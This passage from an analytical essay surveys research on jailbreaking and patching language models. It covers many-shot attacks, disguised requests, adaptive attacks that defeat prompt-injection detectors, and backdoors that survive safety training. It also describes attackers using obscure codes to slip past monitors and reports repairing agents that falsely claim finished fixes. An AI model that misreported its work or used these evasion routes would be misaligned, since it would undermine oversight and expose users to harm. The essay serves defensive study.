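The many-shot strategy, which relies on a long series of invented examples, raises a similar doubt. Llama Guard 2 blocked its ordinary form every time, so the researchers added a sentence to each message to mislead the classifier. A defense could learn to spot that sentence instead of the attack. The unseen version only added more examples, so such a defense would block it easily.

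The researchers also chose all the changed versions in advance, so nobody revised an attack after seeing the new defense. The target models are now old. A current model understands more disguises than Llama 3 8B did, so attackers have more to choose from, but a current classifier should understand them better too.

I think the assumption about monitoring matters more than any of these. The benchmark assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, though too late to stop the answer, but Sangfor considers automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. Suppose a developer notices one successful use in 200. On average, attackers would use the jailbreak successfully 200 times before the developer had its first example, and 6,000 times before it had the 30 that Sangfor's process requires. Learning from a single example would prevent most of those uses. It would not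 prevent the first 200, which is why *Rapid Response* describes the approach as inadequate on its own where one harmful answer can cause great damage.

### Do new jailbreaks reuse old parts?

RapidResponseBench provides an example of every attack strategy before the defense is tested. Developers also want protection against strategies nobody has used yet. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) that this may be possible because new jailbreaks mostly recombine parts of old ones. They call these reusable parts "adversarial skills".

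To test the hypothesis, they took 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the skills from each attack and compressed them into a dictionary of basic skills, and a language model wrote a readable description of each entry. They then asked whether a few entries from earlier attacks were enough to account for an attack that the dictionary had not drawn on. In dictionary learning, the general technique behind this, one approximates each item as a weighted sum

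w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where the s terms are dictionary entries and nearly all the weights are zero. If a new attack needs only three or four entries and the approximation is close, it contains little that is new.

Dabas and colleagues found that earlier skills accounted for unseen attacks in this way, and that the fit kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. If this holds generally, a defender has far fewer skills to cover than there are jailbreaks. With 30 basic skills (an invented number), an attacker can form 4,525 different combinations of up to three. A developer could collect examples of all 30 skills, but hardly of every combination.

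The fact that an attack can be described with old parts is fairly weak evidence, though. An attack can be new even if all its parts are old, and a longer list of old parts will cover more of any attack. Academic papers on attacks also build on one another, so they may recombine known ideas more than a private attacker would. And an attack that is mostly familiar can still succeed because of the part that is new.

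The stronger evidence comes from using the dictionary to train a defense. Dabas and colleagues trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of on separate known attacks. This substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, and the models still refused few harmless requests. The improvement depended on covering more skills, and adding more data alone was not enough. That fits the RapidResponseBench result that training the classifier on copies of one jailbreak helped much less than training it on varied imitations.

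A developer probably gets more protection from one example each of ten different tricks than from a hundred examples of one trick. But public use may mostly supply repeats of the same trick, because people copy whatever currently works.

### When a fix only raises the price

Developers often respond to jailbreaks by fine-tuning the main model on known examples, but *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theory behind this practice remains underexplored. The many-shot attack is a good test of this approach because the attack's strength can be measured by the number of invented examples in the prompt, and a fix that works at one number can fail at another.

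Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, described the attack in 2024. Against Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, it never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. They found that the average probability P of a harmful answer followed a simple law,

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of examples. A smaller left-hand side means that a harmful answer is more likely. C reflects how resistant the model is at the start, α is how quickly additional examples wear that resistance down, and K is a floor that it never drops below.

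The researchers then fine-tuned models to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, and tested the models on attacks with up to 30. This raised C but left α almost unchanged. They got the same result with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system penalizes the harmful ones.

If K is zero, the number of examples an attacker needs is proportional to C^(1/α). Doubling C would lengthen a 100-example attack to 400 examples when α is 0.5 and to 1,600 when α is 0.25. That could be a good patch for a model that can't read 1,600 examples at once. But the amount of text that models could read grew from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 10 million during 2023, and a developer can undo its own patch by launching a version that accepts longer documents. Anil and colleagues also shortened the attack by combining it with another jailbreak,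 which partly reverses the gain in C.

A much simpler patch, a written warning placed before and after the prompt, did better in one of their tests. With 205 examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. The warning cut this to 2%, while showing the model examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. They did not check how the warning affected harmless requests, and an attacker who knew about it could try to word the prompt to counteract it.

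A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. (Panickssery worked on both studies.) The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks paired with proper refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. Adding more attack examples to the prompt then lost most or all of its effect. On three of four test sets, the slope that corresponds to α fell to zero or reversed slightly. The original model was highly vulnerable to prompts with up to 48 examples, and fine-tuning practically eliminated these jailbreaks. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous.

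I suspect the lengths of the training attacks explain much of the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with between 8 and 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so their fix was never tested on an attack longer than those it had learned from. The 2024 fix was tested on attacks three times as long as those it had learned from. On the remaining test set, which came from the same source as some of the training attacks, the slope was about half as steep as before. From it they projected that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times what this model could read, but well below the limit of later models.

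They also tested a defense that only the company hosting a model can enforce. Chat systems use special markers to show which text came from the user and which from the model, and the host can strip these markers from whatever a user types. Attackers then have to make up their own. Stripping the markers alone stopped the attack on three of the four test sets. In the 2024 experiments on Claude 2.0, by contrast, unusual markers seemed to make the attack slightly stronger, so a defense that works on one model may fail on another, even against the same attack.

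### The same request in another form

Many-shot attacks get stronger in a predictable way, but attackers can also change the form of a request without making it longer. In a language game, such as Pig Latin, the speaker alters words by a fixed rule that a listener can reverse. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) used such games to disguise harmful requests. They also invented games whose rules they could adjust slightly, so that they could vary how much the form they tested differed from the form a model had trained on.

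In both open and closed models, fine-tuning a model to refuse requests in one form failed to protect it against even minimal variations. *Jailbroken* described this problem, mismatched generalization, in 2023, and here it occurs even between very similar requests.

That looks hard to reconcile with RapidResponseBench, where a defense trained on some ciphers was tested on a different one and the best defense did well on changed versions overall. One possible explanation is that a classifier in front of the model only has to decide whether to block, and the fact that a text looks encoded may be reason enough. Long and colleagues tested the model's own refusals, and a model that must still answer harmless requests in odd forms has to decode each one and judge what it asks for. If this is right, classifiers will generalize better across disguises wherever the developer can block the disguise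 itself, which it can't do for a form that many honest users need.

For example, models tend to refuse plainly worded harmful requests more reliably in widely used languages than in rare ones, but jailbreaks can work better in the widely used languages. A developer that tests a patch only in English therefore can't tell how well it works in other languages, and testing with plain requests might mislead the developer about which languages are most vulnerable to jailbreaks.

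### Small patches between releases

All these fixes either retrain something or put a filter around it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller change that a developer could ship between major versions. The patch leaves the main model unchanged and places a short sequence of learned numbers in front of every input. The sequence works a bit like a standing instruction, except that training chooses the numbers directly, so they needn't correspond to any words.

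Arif and colleagues train a patch that makes a model behave like a safer reference model. For Llama 2, an older Meta model, the patch adds about 0.003% to the number of parameters, which would be about 210,000 for a model with 7 billion. In tests on toxic language, bias and refusal of harmful requests, patching improved the models about as much as replacing them with a safer model would have, and their writing stayed fluent. Developers can also combine several patches.

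Such a patch can work against a new jailbreak only if the developer has a reference model that resists it. If the developer already has one, the patch may bring that resistance to users months before the next release. Otherwise the developer must first produce one, for example by fine-tuning a model on imitations of the jailbreak, and the patch will probably generalize no further than that training did.

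The method suits companies whose customers run their own copies, since a small file is easy to send out. A developer that serves the model itself needs it less, but might still prefer a patch it can withdraw within minutes if harmless requests start to fail.

### Same prompt, same mechanism, new mechanism

A patch may stop the exact prompt that the developer saw, other prompts that use the same mechanism, or prompts that use a mechanism the developer has never seen. Success rates for these three kinds of prompt are not comparable with each other, even when papers describe all of the attacks as "unseen".

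Tensor Trust, a 2023 online game, shows how quickly protection can fade as the wording of attacks changes. Each player guarded a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and other players typed text to trick the model into granting access. Victims could read every attack against them and rewrite their instructions. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 563,349 attack records from the game, dating from June 2023 to February 2024.

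The study measured how much less often similar attacks succeeded against players who had changed their defenses after a break-in. Attacks also vary in effectiveness for other reasons, so the study subtracted the change in the same attacks' success against other players over the same period. It grouped attacks by how much of their text overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Later attacks counted | Extra fall in success rate after the fix | 95% interval |
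|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 47 points | 36 to 61 |
| Overlap of at least 0.8 | 38 points | 27 to 50 |
| Overlap of at least 0.6 | 24.5 points | 13 to 36 |
| Overlap of at least 0.5 | 16.5 points | 6 to 29 |

About two-thirds of the benefit disappeared between the exact text and the loosest group, even though most attacks in that group were still edited copies of one another. In a check of pairs with an overlap of at least 0.6, a person who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 98% used the same technique. The looser groups also include exact repeats, so the protection against reworded attacks alone was probably weaker than the table suggests. (Each row draws on a somewhat different set of 126 to 203 break-ins, which may account for part of the decline.)

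The exact text of an attack succeeded 86% of the time before the defense changed and still succeeded 36% of the time afterwards. The defenders were amateurs, mostly rewriting instructions for GPT-3.5, so a developer's patch should do better. But rewriting instructions is also a developer's quickest fix, and these results are a reason not to rely on it for long.

The fine-tuned classifier in RapidResponseBench kept far more of its effect when the attacks changed, so it was the best of these fixes at stopping other prompts with the same mechanism. The language games show that this kind of generalization can also fail. A model that learned to refuse only the old code may treat a new one as a very different input, even though a person would see little change. Developers therefore can't assume that a patch covers a whole family of attacks just because the attacks look alike to people.

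New mechanisms are harder to test because researchers have to decide what counts as new. If Dabas and colleagues are right, many apparently new mechanisms combine familiar skills, and training on those skills gives some protection in advance. "Steering" defenses, which adjust a model's internal signals as it runs so that a jailbreak prompt triggers a refusal, have done worse. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that existing versions learn from a fixed set of jailbreaks and fail on attacks outside it. It proposes simulating the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak, then training the defense against the simulated state.

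RapidResponseBench could test defenses against new kinds of attack with little extra work. Researchers would train the classifier on five of the six strategies, attack it with the sixth, and repeat this, holding out each strategy in turn. The reduction in successful attacks would probably be well below the 15-fold reduction for variants of known attacks, but it would better indicate how the classifier would perform when a new kind of jailbreak first appears.

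## Experiments in which the attacker responds to the fix

RapidResponseBench tests defenses on a fixed list of changed attacks, all chosen before any defense was trained. Real attackers try a prompt, see it fail and revise it. An attack revised in response to a defense is called an adaptive attack. The list contains no adaptive attacks, so a defense can block everything on it and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

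*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection one safety classifier loses when attackers adapt. The classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, was placed in front of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It cut the success rate of existing jailbreak prompts by about two-thirds, from 25.6% to 8.2%. Two automated attackers then revised their prompts in response to the model's answers. One succeeded on 50% of the harmful requests without the classifier and 40% with it. The other succeeded on 98% either way. Revising the prompts made the attacks stronger even without the classifier, and it removed most of the protection the classifier had added.

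### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defenses added instructions to the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four screened text with a detector, and two relied on a check that was meant to be hidden from the attacker. Prompt injections from a fixed benchmark had a reported success rate of 2% against one of the specially trained models, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

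Many of these results came from an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario but usually needed far fewer. The table shows how well prompt injections worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, with seven of the defenses.

| Defense added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts before the first success |
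|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat every challenge.

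A fixed test can make even a model with no added defense look perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, resisted the fixed attack every time without any of these defenses, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Marking which text to trust reduced that to 47%. A developer that used only the fixed attack would have seen a 0% success rate with or without this defense, and couldn't have told whether it helped. The same defense did practically nothing for Gemini.

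PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Some of its apparent strength may come from blocking so much, and a version that customers would tolerate might stop fewer attacks.

These results don't mean that an attacker would beat a commercial service nine times out of ten. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, so they deliberately left the cost of breaking it aside. Their search could fail hundreds of times without losing an account, and it received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service could keep to itself. Suppose a developer suspended any account after 20 failed injections. That would have interrupted more than half of the successful searches against PIGuard, but fewer than half of those against Gemini alone. (The victim's account is no use for this,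 but an attacker who tests injections on the real service needs an account too.)

The defenses also stayed the same after they failed, whereas a developer that serves its own model can study the successful attack and change the defense again. The study therefore shows that attackers who adapt to a given defense can usually get past it, but not how long a successful attack keeps working when the developer can respond.

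Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Nothing in an email or web page can add a step to such a plan, so the fix covers every wording of the attack, including those nobody has thought of. But it works only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, so an agent asked to read a message and do whatever it requires can't use it.

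### Repeated patches in Go

Patches and new attacks are easier to track in the board game Go, because every game has a winner and researchers can replay old attacks against new versions. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues published an attack that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs could defeat the attacking program, but it had learned to build a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged.

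KataGo's developer had already begun to patch this weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The patch worked well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the patched versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Against the December 2023 version, one new attacker won 65% of games with a different form of the ring. Another won 91% with an unrelated trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones, although KataGo searched less deeply in those games.

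In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, longer ring and won 75% of its games.

They also tried two defenses of their own, but neither removed the blind spot. One automated the whole cycle for nine rounds, with an attacker looking for a weakness and the defender training against it in each round. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different design, in case the old design caused the blind spot.

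| Defending program | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search per move, in "visits" | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (unrelated trick) | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| After nine automated rounds | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| After nine automated rounds (separately trained attacker) | 81% | 512 | 5% |
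| New network design | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

Visits measure how much the program searches before it moves, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The compute shares include all the earlier training that each attacker built on, which explains the 467%. The newly designed program had only a short training run, and adapting an existing attacker to it took less compute than that run.

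Extra search protected the defender against some attacks. The attacker that won 81% of games against the program hardened over nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched eight times as much. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version still won 56% when that version searched with 65,536 visits. Language models can also spend more computation on each answer, which may likewise protect them against some attacks more than others.

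Hardening also made the program a weaker player. After the nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games against the unhardened version. A language model's developer faces a similar trade-off when a patch makes the model worse at ordinary requests.

All the rings look like the same trick to a person, and amateurs can learn the defense in a few minutes and apply it to any ring. But KataGo learned something much narrower from each batch of examples. Language models failed in the same way in the experiments with invented language games, where they learned to refuse requests in one disguise but not in a slightly different one.

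Computing requirements favored the defender more than the win rates did. In the nine automated rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, and with a little search, each hardened version generally beat every earlier attacker. The defender kept losing because each round ended with a new attack, not because its patches failed or took too much computing. If a developer can fix an exploit with a fraction of the effort it took to find, attackers may have a working exploit only part of the time, even if they can always find another one.

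Patching did not clearly increase the computing needed for the next attack. Adapting an attacker to the December 2023 version of KataGo took 1,098 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Adapting one to the May 2024 version took only 293, less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a slow training schedule and some bad luck in the earlier attempt.

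A robust Go program should be easy to build, since the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones. Language models accept any text, so they may well be harder to protect. But the Go attackers could query a frozen copy of their target as often as they liked, whereas a centrally served model might change before such a long search finished.

### When both sides spend more

A developer that keeps losing to new attacks could train its model against more of them. Whether this works depends on how much effort attackers need to respond. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models that sort text into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. Safety classifiers do the same kind of job.

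The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round of defensive training, the researchers attacked the current version of the model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacks from the pool and ordinary examples. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and more rounds brought it below 5%.

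Attackers could undo this by spending more as well. One can write the computing A that an attacker needs for a given success rate as

A = k × D^s,

where D is the defender's spending on training against attacks and k is a constant. If s is 1, each doubling by the defender forces the attacker to double too. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 at every model size they examined. With an s of 0.5, for example (an invented value), a defender that spends four times as much only makes the attacker spend twice as much. If both sides quadruple their budgets, the attacker comes out ahead.

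Larger models helped the defender in a different way, because they were harder to attack after the same defensive effort, measured as a share of their original training. Growth in model size could therefore eventually outweigh the low value of s. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense might then take less effort than attack, but this extends the trend beyond the models they tested. Without defensive training, larger models were only sometimes more robust than small ones.

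*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the same data to calculate how much defensive training a model needs as it grows. The compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much compute for defensive training, while its original training on the same amount of text would take ten times as much. Defense's share of training compute would therefore shrink as models grow. The exponent is fairly uncertain (0.42 to 0.78), and the calculation doesn't account for attackers who also use more compute.

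Larger models also generalized better to some changed attacks. Howe and colleagues trained large and small models against hostile text at the end of a message, then tested them with that text elsewhere in the message. Large models kept most of their resistance when the text was nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted hostile text at the beginning.

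Canale's own experiments had a similar result with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. A trainer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with at most a few hundred training examples. When the trainer didn't know the trigger, the backdoor survived safety training in four of five model sizes. So spending more on defense helps most when the defender already knows roughly what to train against.

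The main attack that Howe and colleagues used needs access to the model's internals, which a developer can keep private. An outside attacker would have to use less efficient methods and pay for each query. This raises the starting cost of an attack, but probably doesn't remove the attackers' advantage if they also have far more to spend.

### A defense that learns between attacks

A developer can respond to an adaptive attacker without waiting for a retraining run. Le and colleagues built a system that learns while attacks are still going on, without changing the model itself. After each conversation or task, a judge reads the full record. If the model did something harmful, the system writes a rule that describes the warning signs and the right response, and files it under a more general rule where possible. For each later request, the system adds the most relevant rules to the model's instructions.

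They compared this with four defenses that stay the same, using the two automated attackers from the Llama Guard test. The table shows one of the four, SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules from a stored collection. SafeHarbor did better than the other three in every row except the second, where DRIFT held the attacker to 79.7%.

| Model under attack | No defense | SafeHarbor | Learning defense |
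|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, first attacker | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, second attacker | 98.0% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| GLM 5.2, first attacker | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| GLM 5.2, second attacker | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3, first attacker | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |
| Kimi K3, second attacker | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The first attacker compromised fixed defenses on DeepSeek V4 Flash in roughly one episode in three, and Le and colleagues use this figure to summarize their results for fixed defenses. Other results differed widely from this figure. The second attacker beat both Llama Guard and SafeHarbor more than nine times in ten, while on Kimi K3 SafeHarbor failed in only about one case in eight. The learning defense had its largest advantage on the weakest model and a much smaller one on Kimi K3.

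In a series of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash, the second attacker succeeded on 98 without a defense and 10 with the learning defense. Most of those 10 successes came early, before the defense had learned many rules. Successful attacks took a median of 11.5 rounds of revision with the defense, compared with three without it. If many people attack the same served model, the defense would learn enough from the first few to stop the others.

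The test made this easier than it would be in practice, since one attacker made all 100 requests using one general approach, and rules from its early successes were likely to fit its later attempts. In another test, Le and colleagues stopped the learning after 100 requests and let the attacker continue. Cumulative attack success was 23.4% without a defense, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when learning continued, so the early rules provided most of the protection. Le and colleagues expect the system to do worse against attacks that differ substantially from anything it has seen.

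The system also depends on the judge detecting the harm, and the judge was the same model that had just been fooled. It read the whole record afterwards, which may explain why it still caught so much. The judge also flagged some harmless tasks because they included steps that looked suspicious out of context, and the system then wrote rules that blocked similar harmless tasks. On one set of tasks, a frozen collection of rules raised unnecessary refusals from zero to 5.1%. Attackers might learn to trigger such rules deliberately, so a developer would want to check new rules before applying them to every user.

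### A contest between software agents

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), an AI defender and an AI attacker could respond to each other in five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. The defender repaired vulnerable software, and the attacker tried to break it again. The defender changed the code before the attacker's turn in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

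These 115 wins are weaker evidence than 115 independent wins would be, because the agents continued the same sessions from round to round and changes to the software carried over. An attacker that found one weakness the defender never understood could use it to win many rounds. One environment supplied 49 of the 117 rounds, including both of the defender's wins.

The scoring was also strict. The defender won only if its repair built correctly, stopped the attack and left the software working, so a repair that broke the program counted as a win for the attacker. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, the defender's patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. It is unknown how many of the attacker's other wins happened this way.

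In a separate measurement, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of the 524 intervals (about 18%) in which a change had stopped the original exploit. Some of these tests ran before the defender had finished its work, and exploits that nobody tried might also have succeeded. Even so, the result suggests that many of the attacker's 115 wins came from repairs that failed outright rather than from new attacks on good repairs.

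The attacker in this contest could read each patch, but users of a centrally served model see only that a prompt has stopped working. They have to guess whether the developer retrained the model, added a classifier or flagged their account. Nasr and colleagues' tests of MELON, the defense with the hidden check, give some idea of how much this secrecy helps the developer. On a Meta model, their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when given no information about the defense, and in 95% when given its full design. Secrecy therefore stopped the attack in about one scenario in five, which is useful but far from enough to rely on.

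### Does automation help both sides equally?

AI agents now find new attack methods themselves. The attacking model that OpenAI trained for its Atlas browser came up with prompt-injection strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some led the browser agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI retrains the Atlas agent against such attacks and also uses them to improve its monitoring and the instructions it gives the agent. When the company sees outsiders use a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same system and look for related weaknesses. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much harder Atlas became to attack. The company thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

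Google DeepMind followed a similar sequence with Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The company tested defenses against fixed attacks and then adaptive ones, trained Gemini on examples of attacks, and ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5. Nasr and colleagues' search later succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, with a median of 13 attempts. The training didn't stop a persistent attacker. It may still have helped, but Nasr and colleagues didn't test a version of Gemini without it for comparison.

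Developers can run an automated search for attacks under better conditions than outsiders can, because their attacking models can read the target's private reasoning and can't be banned. In the Go experiments, finding attacks took far more resources than any other part of the defender's work. If finding them took fewer resources, a developer could train against many more attacks before release, which would help the developer more than it would help an attacker who needs only one.

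Outsiders can also automate attacks, and they don't need the best models. In one of Le and colleagues' tests, the freely available DeepSeek V4 Flash attacked GLM 5.2, which is harder to jailbreak. When GLM 5.2 had no defense, the attacks succeeded on about 23% of requests. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that if both sides' tools improve equally, attackers gain more on a model of a given size. A developer can offset this by using much more computing power than any attacker, as long as it can afford to.

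Better models may not improve attack and repair equally either. Heldt and colleagues had three AI systems try to exploit and then repair the same 209 known software flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, exploited 161 and repaired 175. The newer GPT-5.5, with the same supporting software, exploited 201 and repaired 178, so nearly all the improvement was in attack. This pattern is not general, because results varied across other systems and types of flaw, and repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five environments with nonpublic flaws. Repairing code is also quite different from retraining a model, and Sangfor's agents updated its filter with little human help.

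Repairing agents also often claim to have finished when they haven't. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, and nine of those repairs fell short in outside tests. A repairing agent may not discover such a mistake until someone else attacks, whereas an attacking agent discovers its own as soon as its exploit fails. A developer that automates its patches therefore needs separate tests that include attacks revised after each patch.

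## Timed expert tests, bounties and public competitions

The experiments above measure how often an attack succeeds. Governments and developers also ask skilled people to break real products, and sometimes record how long it takes them. Attack time reflects the effort an attacker needs more closely than a success rate does, though Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute does this work, calls it a "pretty rough metric".

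### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the details behind the fortyfold increase that Davies described. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two models released between 2024 and 2025. The first model's jailbreak took 10 minutes to find and worked on 98% of the forbidden requests, while the second's took seven hours and worked on 89%.

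These times measure different kinds of work. For the first model, the expert only had to find and apply a published attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. The second model required a new attack. The developers had clearly made progress, since a public attack was no longer enough, but the comparison doesn't show that inventing an attack had become forty times harder. If somebody had posted the seven-hour attack online, the next person might have needed only 10 minutes to use it, until the developers patched it.

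Seven hours is also not much work for a group of attackers. The queue example assumed four new exploits a month. At seven hours each, that takes 28 hours of expert work, which one person could do part-time. (The real figure would probably be higher, because a developer that patches each exploit should make the next one harder to find.)

The institute's other timings varied nearly as much as the first pair.

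| What the institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model anyone can download and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Developers focus their safeguards on biology, and some of their monitoring models check only for biological misuse. Such misuse may also be easier to block because fewer legitimate requests resemble it. Even so, some models answered certain malicious biology requests without any jailbreak.

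Each timing comes from very few tests, so the exact ratios mean little. For the comparisons in the table, the institute counted a jailbreak only if it got the model to give forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would. The 98% and 89% for the first pair measure only how often the model complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Still, it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so by 2025 the best defenses had made attacks take longer to develop but had not prevented them.

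### Does a smarter model resist better?

Public competitions collect attacks from a large crowd instead of a few specialists, so they give some evidence on whether more capable models are better at recognizing when someone is trying to trick them, as many people once expected. The institute and the company Gray Swan AI ran a competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules in a range of situations. The institute then compared the average success rate of selected attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

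More capable models were slightly more robust, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The AI Security Institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort each developer put into building and testing its defenses. GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and the selected attacks didn't adapt to each model, so another test might find a somewhat stronger link between capability and robustness.

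Improving the main model without improving the smaller model that monitors it can even help attackers, because it becomes more likely that the main model understands an obscure code that the monitor doesn't. An attacker can then use that code to hold a conversation with the main model that the monitor can't follow.

### The tests of 2026

In 2026 the institute's published results for OpenAI were more about cybersecurity than biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

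Defenses may have improved even though the two times, six hours and seven hours, are similar. The seven-hour test was about biology, the best-defended subject, and a six-hour defense in cybersecurity may be a large improvement on what came before.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on the next model, in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. Before the launch in July 2026, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

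This is probably the best public evidence of what happens when experts keep attacking a leading model that its developer keeps patching. OpenAI's fixes didn't generalize far enough to stop the experts, but they may have slowed them down. The system card doesn't give the hours for each round, so we can't tell. If the first jailbreak took two hours and the last took nine, for example, the patches made a considerable difference even though the experts succeeded in every round.

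The testers also had help no ordinary attacker gets. They could read the monitoring model's private reasoning and the exact wording of the safety policy, and they immediately saw how the classifiers labeled each attempt. Their hours therefore understate the work an outsider would need, possibly by a lot.

Four private red-teaming organizations had similar access from June 3, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of software-security tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none.

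The long tasks may explain why the safeguards did so well even before those fixes. If a task takes 100 steps and the monitors check each one independently, a jailbreak that passes 98% of the checks completes only about 13% of the tasks. Real checks aren't independent, since a disguise that gets past a monitor once will often get past it again. Even so, a jailbreak that almost always works on single questions may be much less useful for a long cyberattack. The fall from 10% to zero is for that one attack, so it doesn't show how well its variants would have worked.

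OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement in the model's own refusals, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how long an expert would now take to break the whole system.

### The same 1,500 attacks on every model

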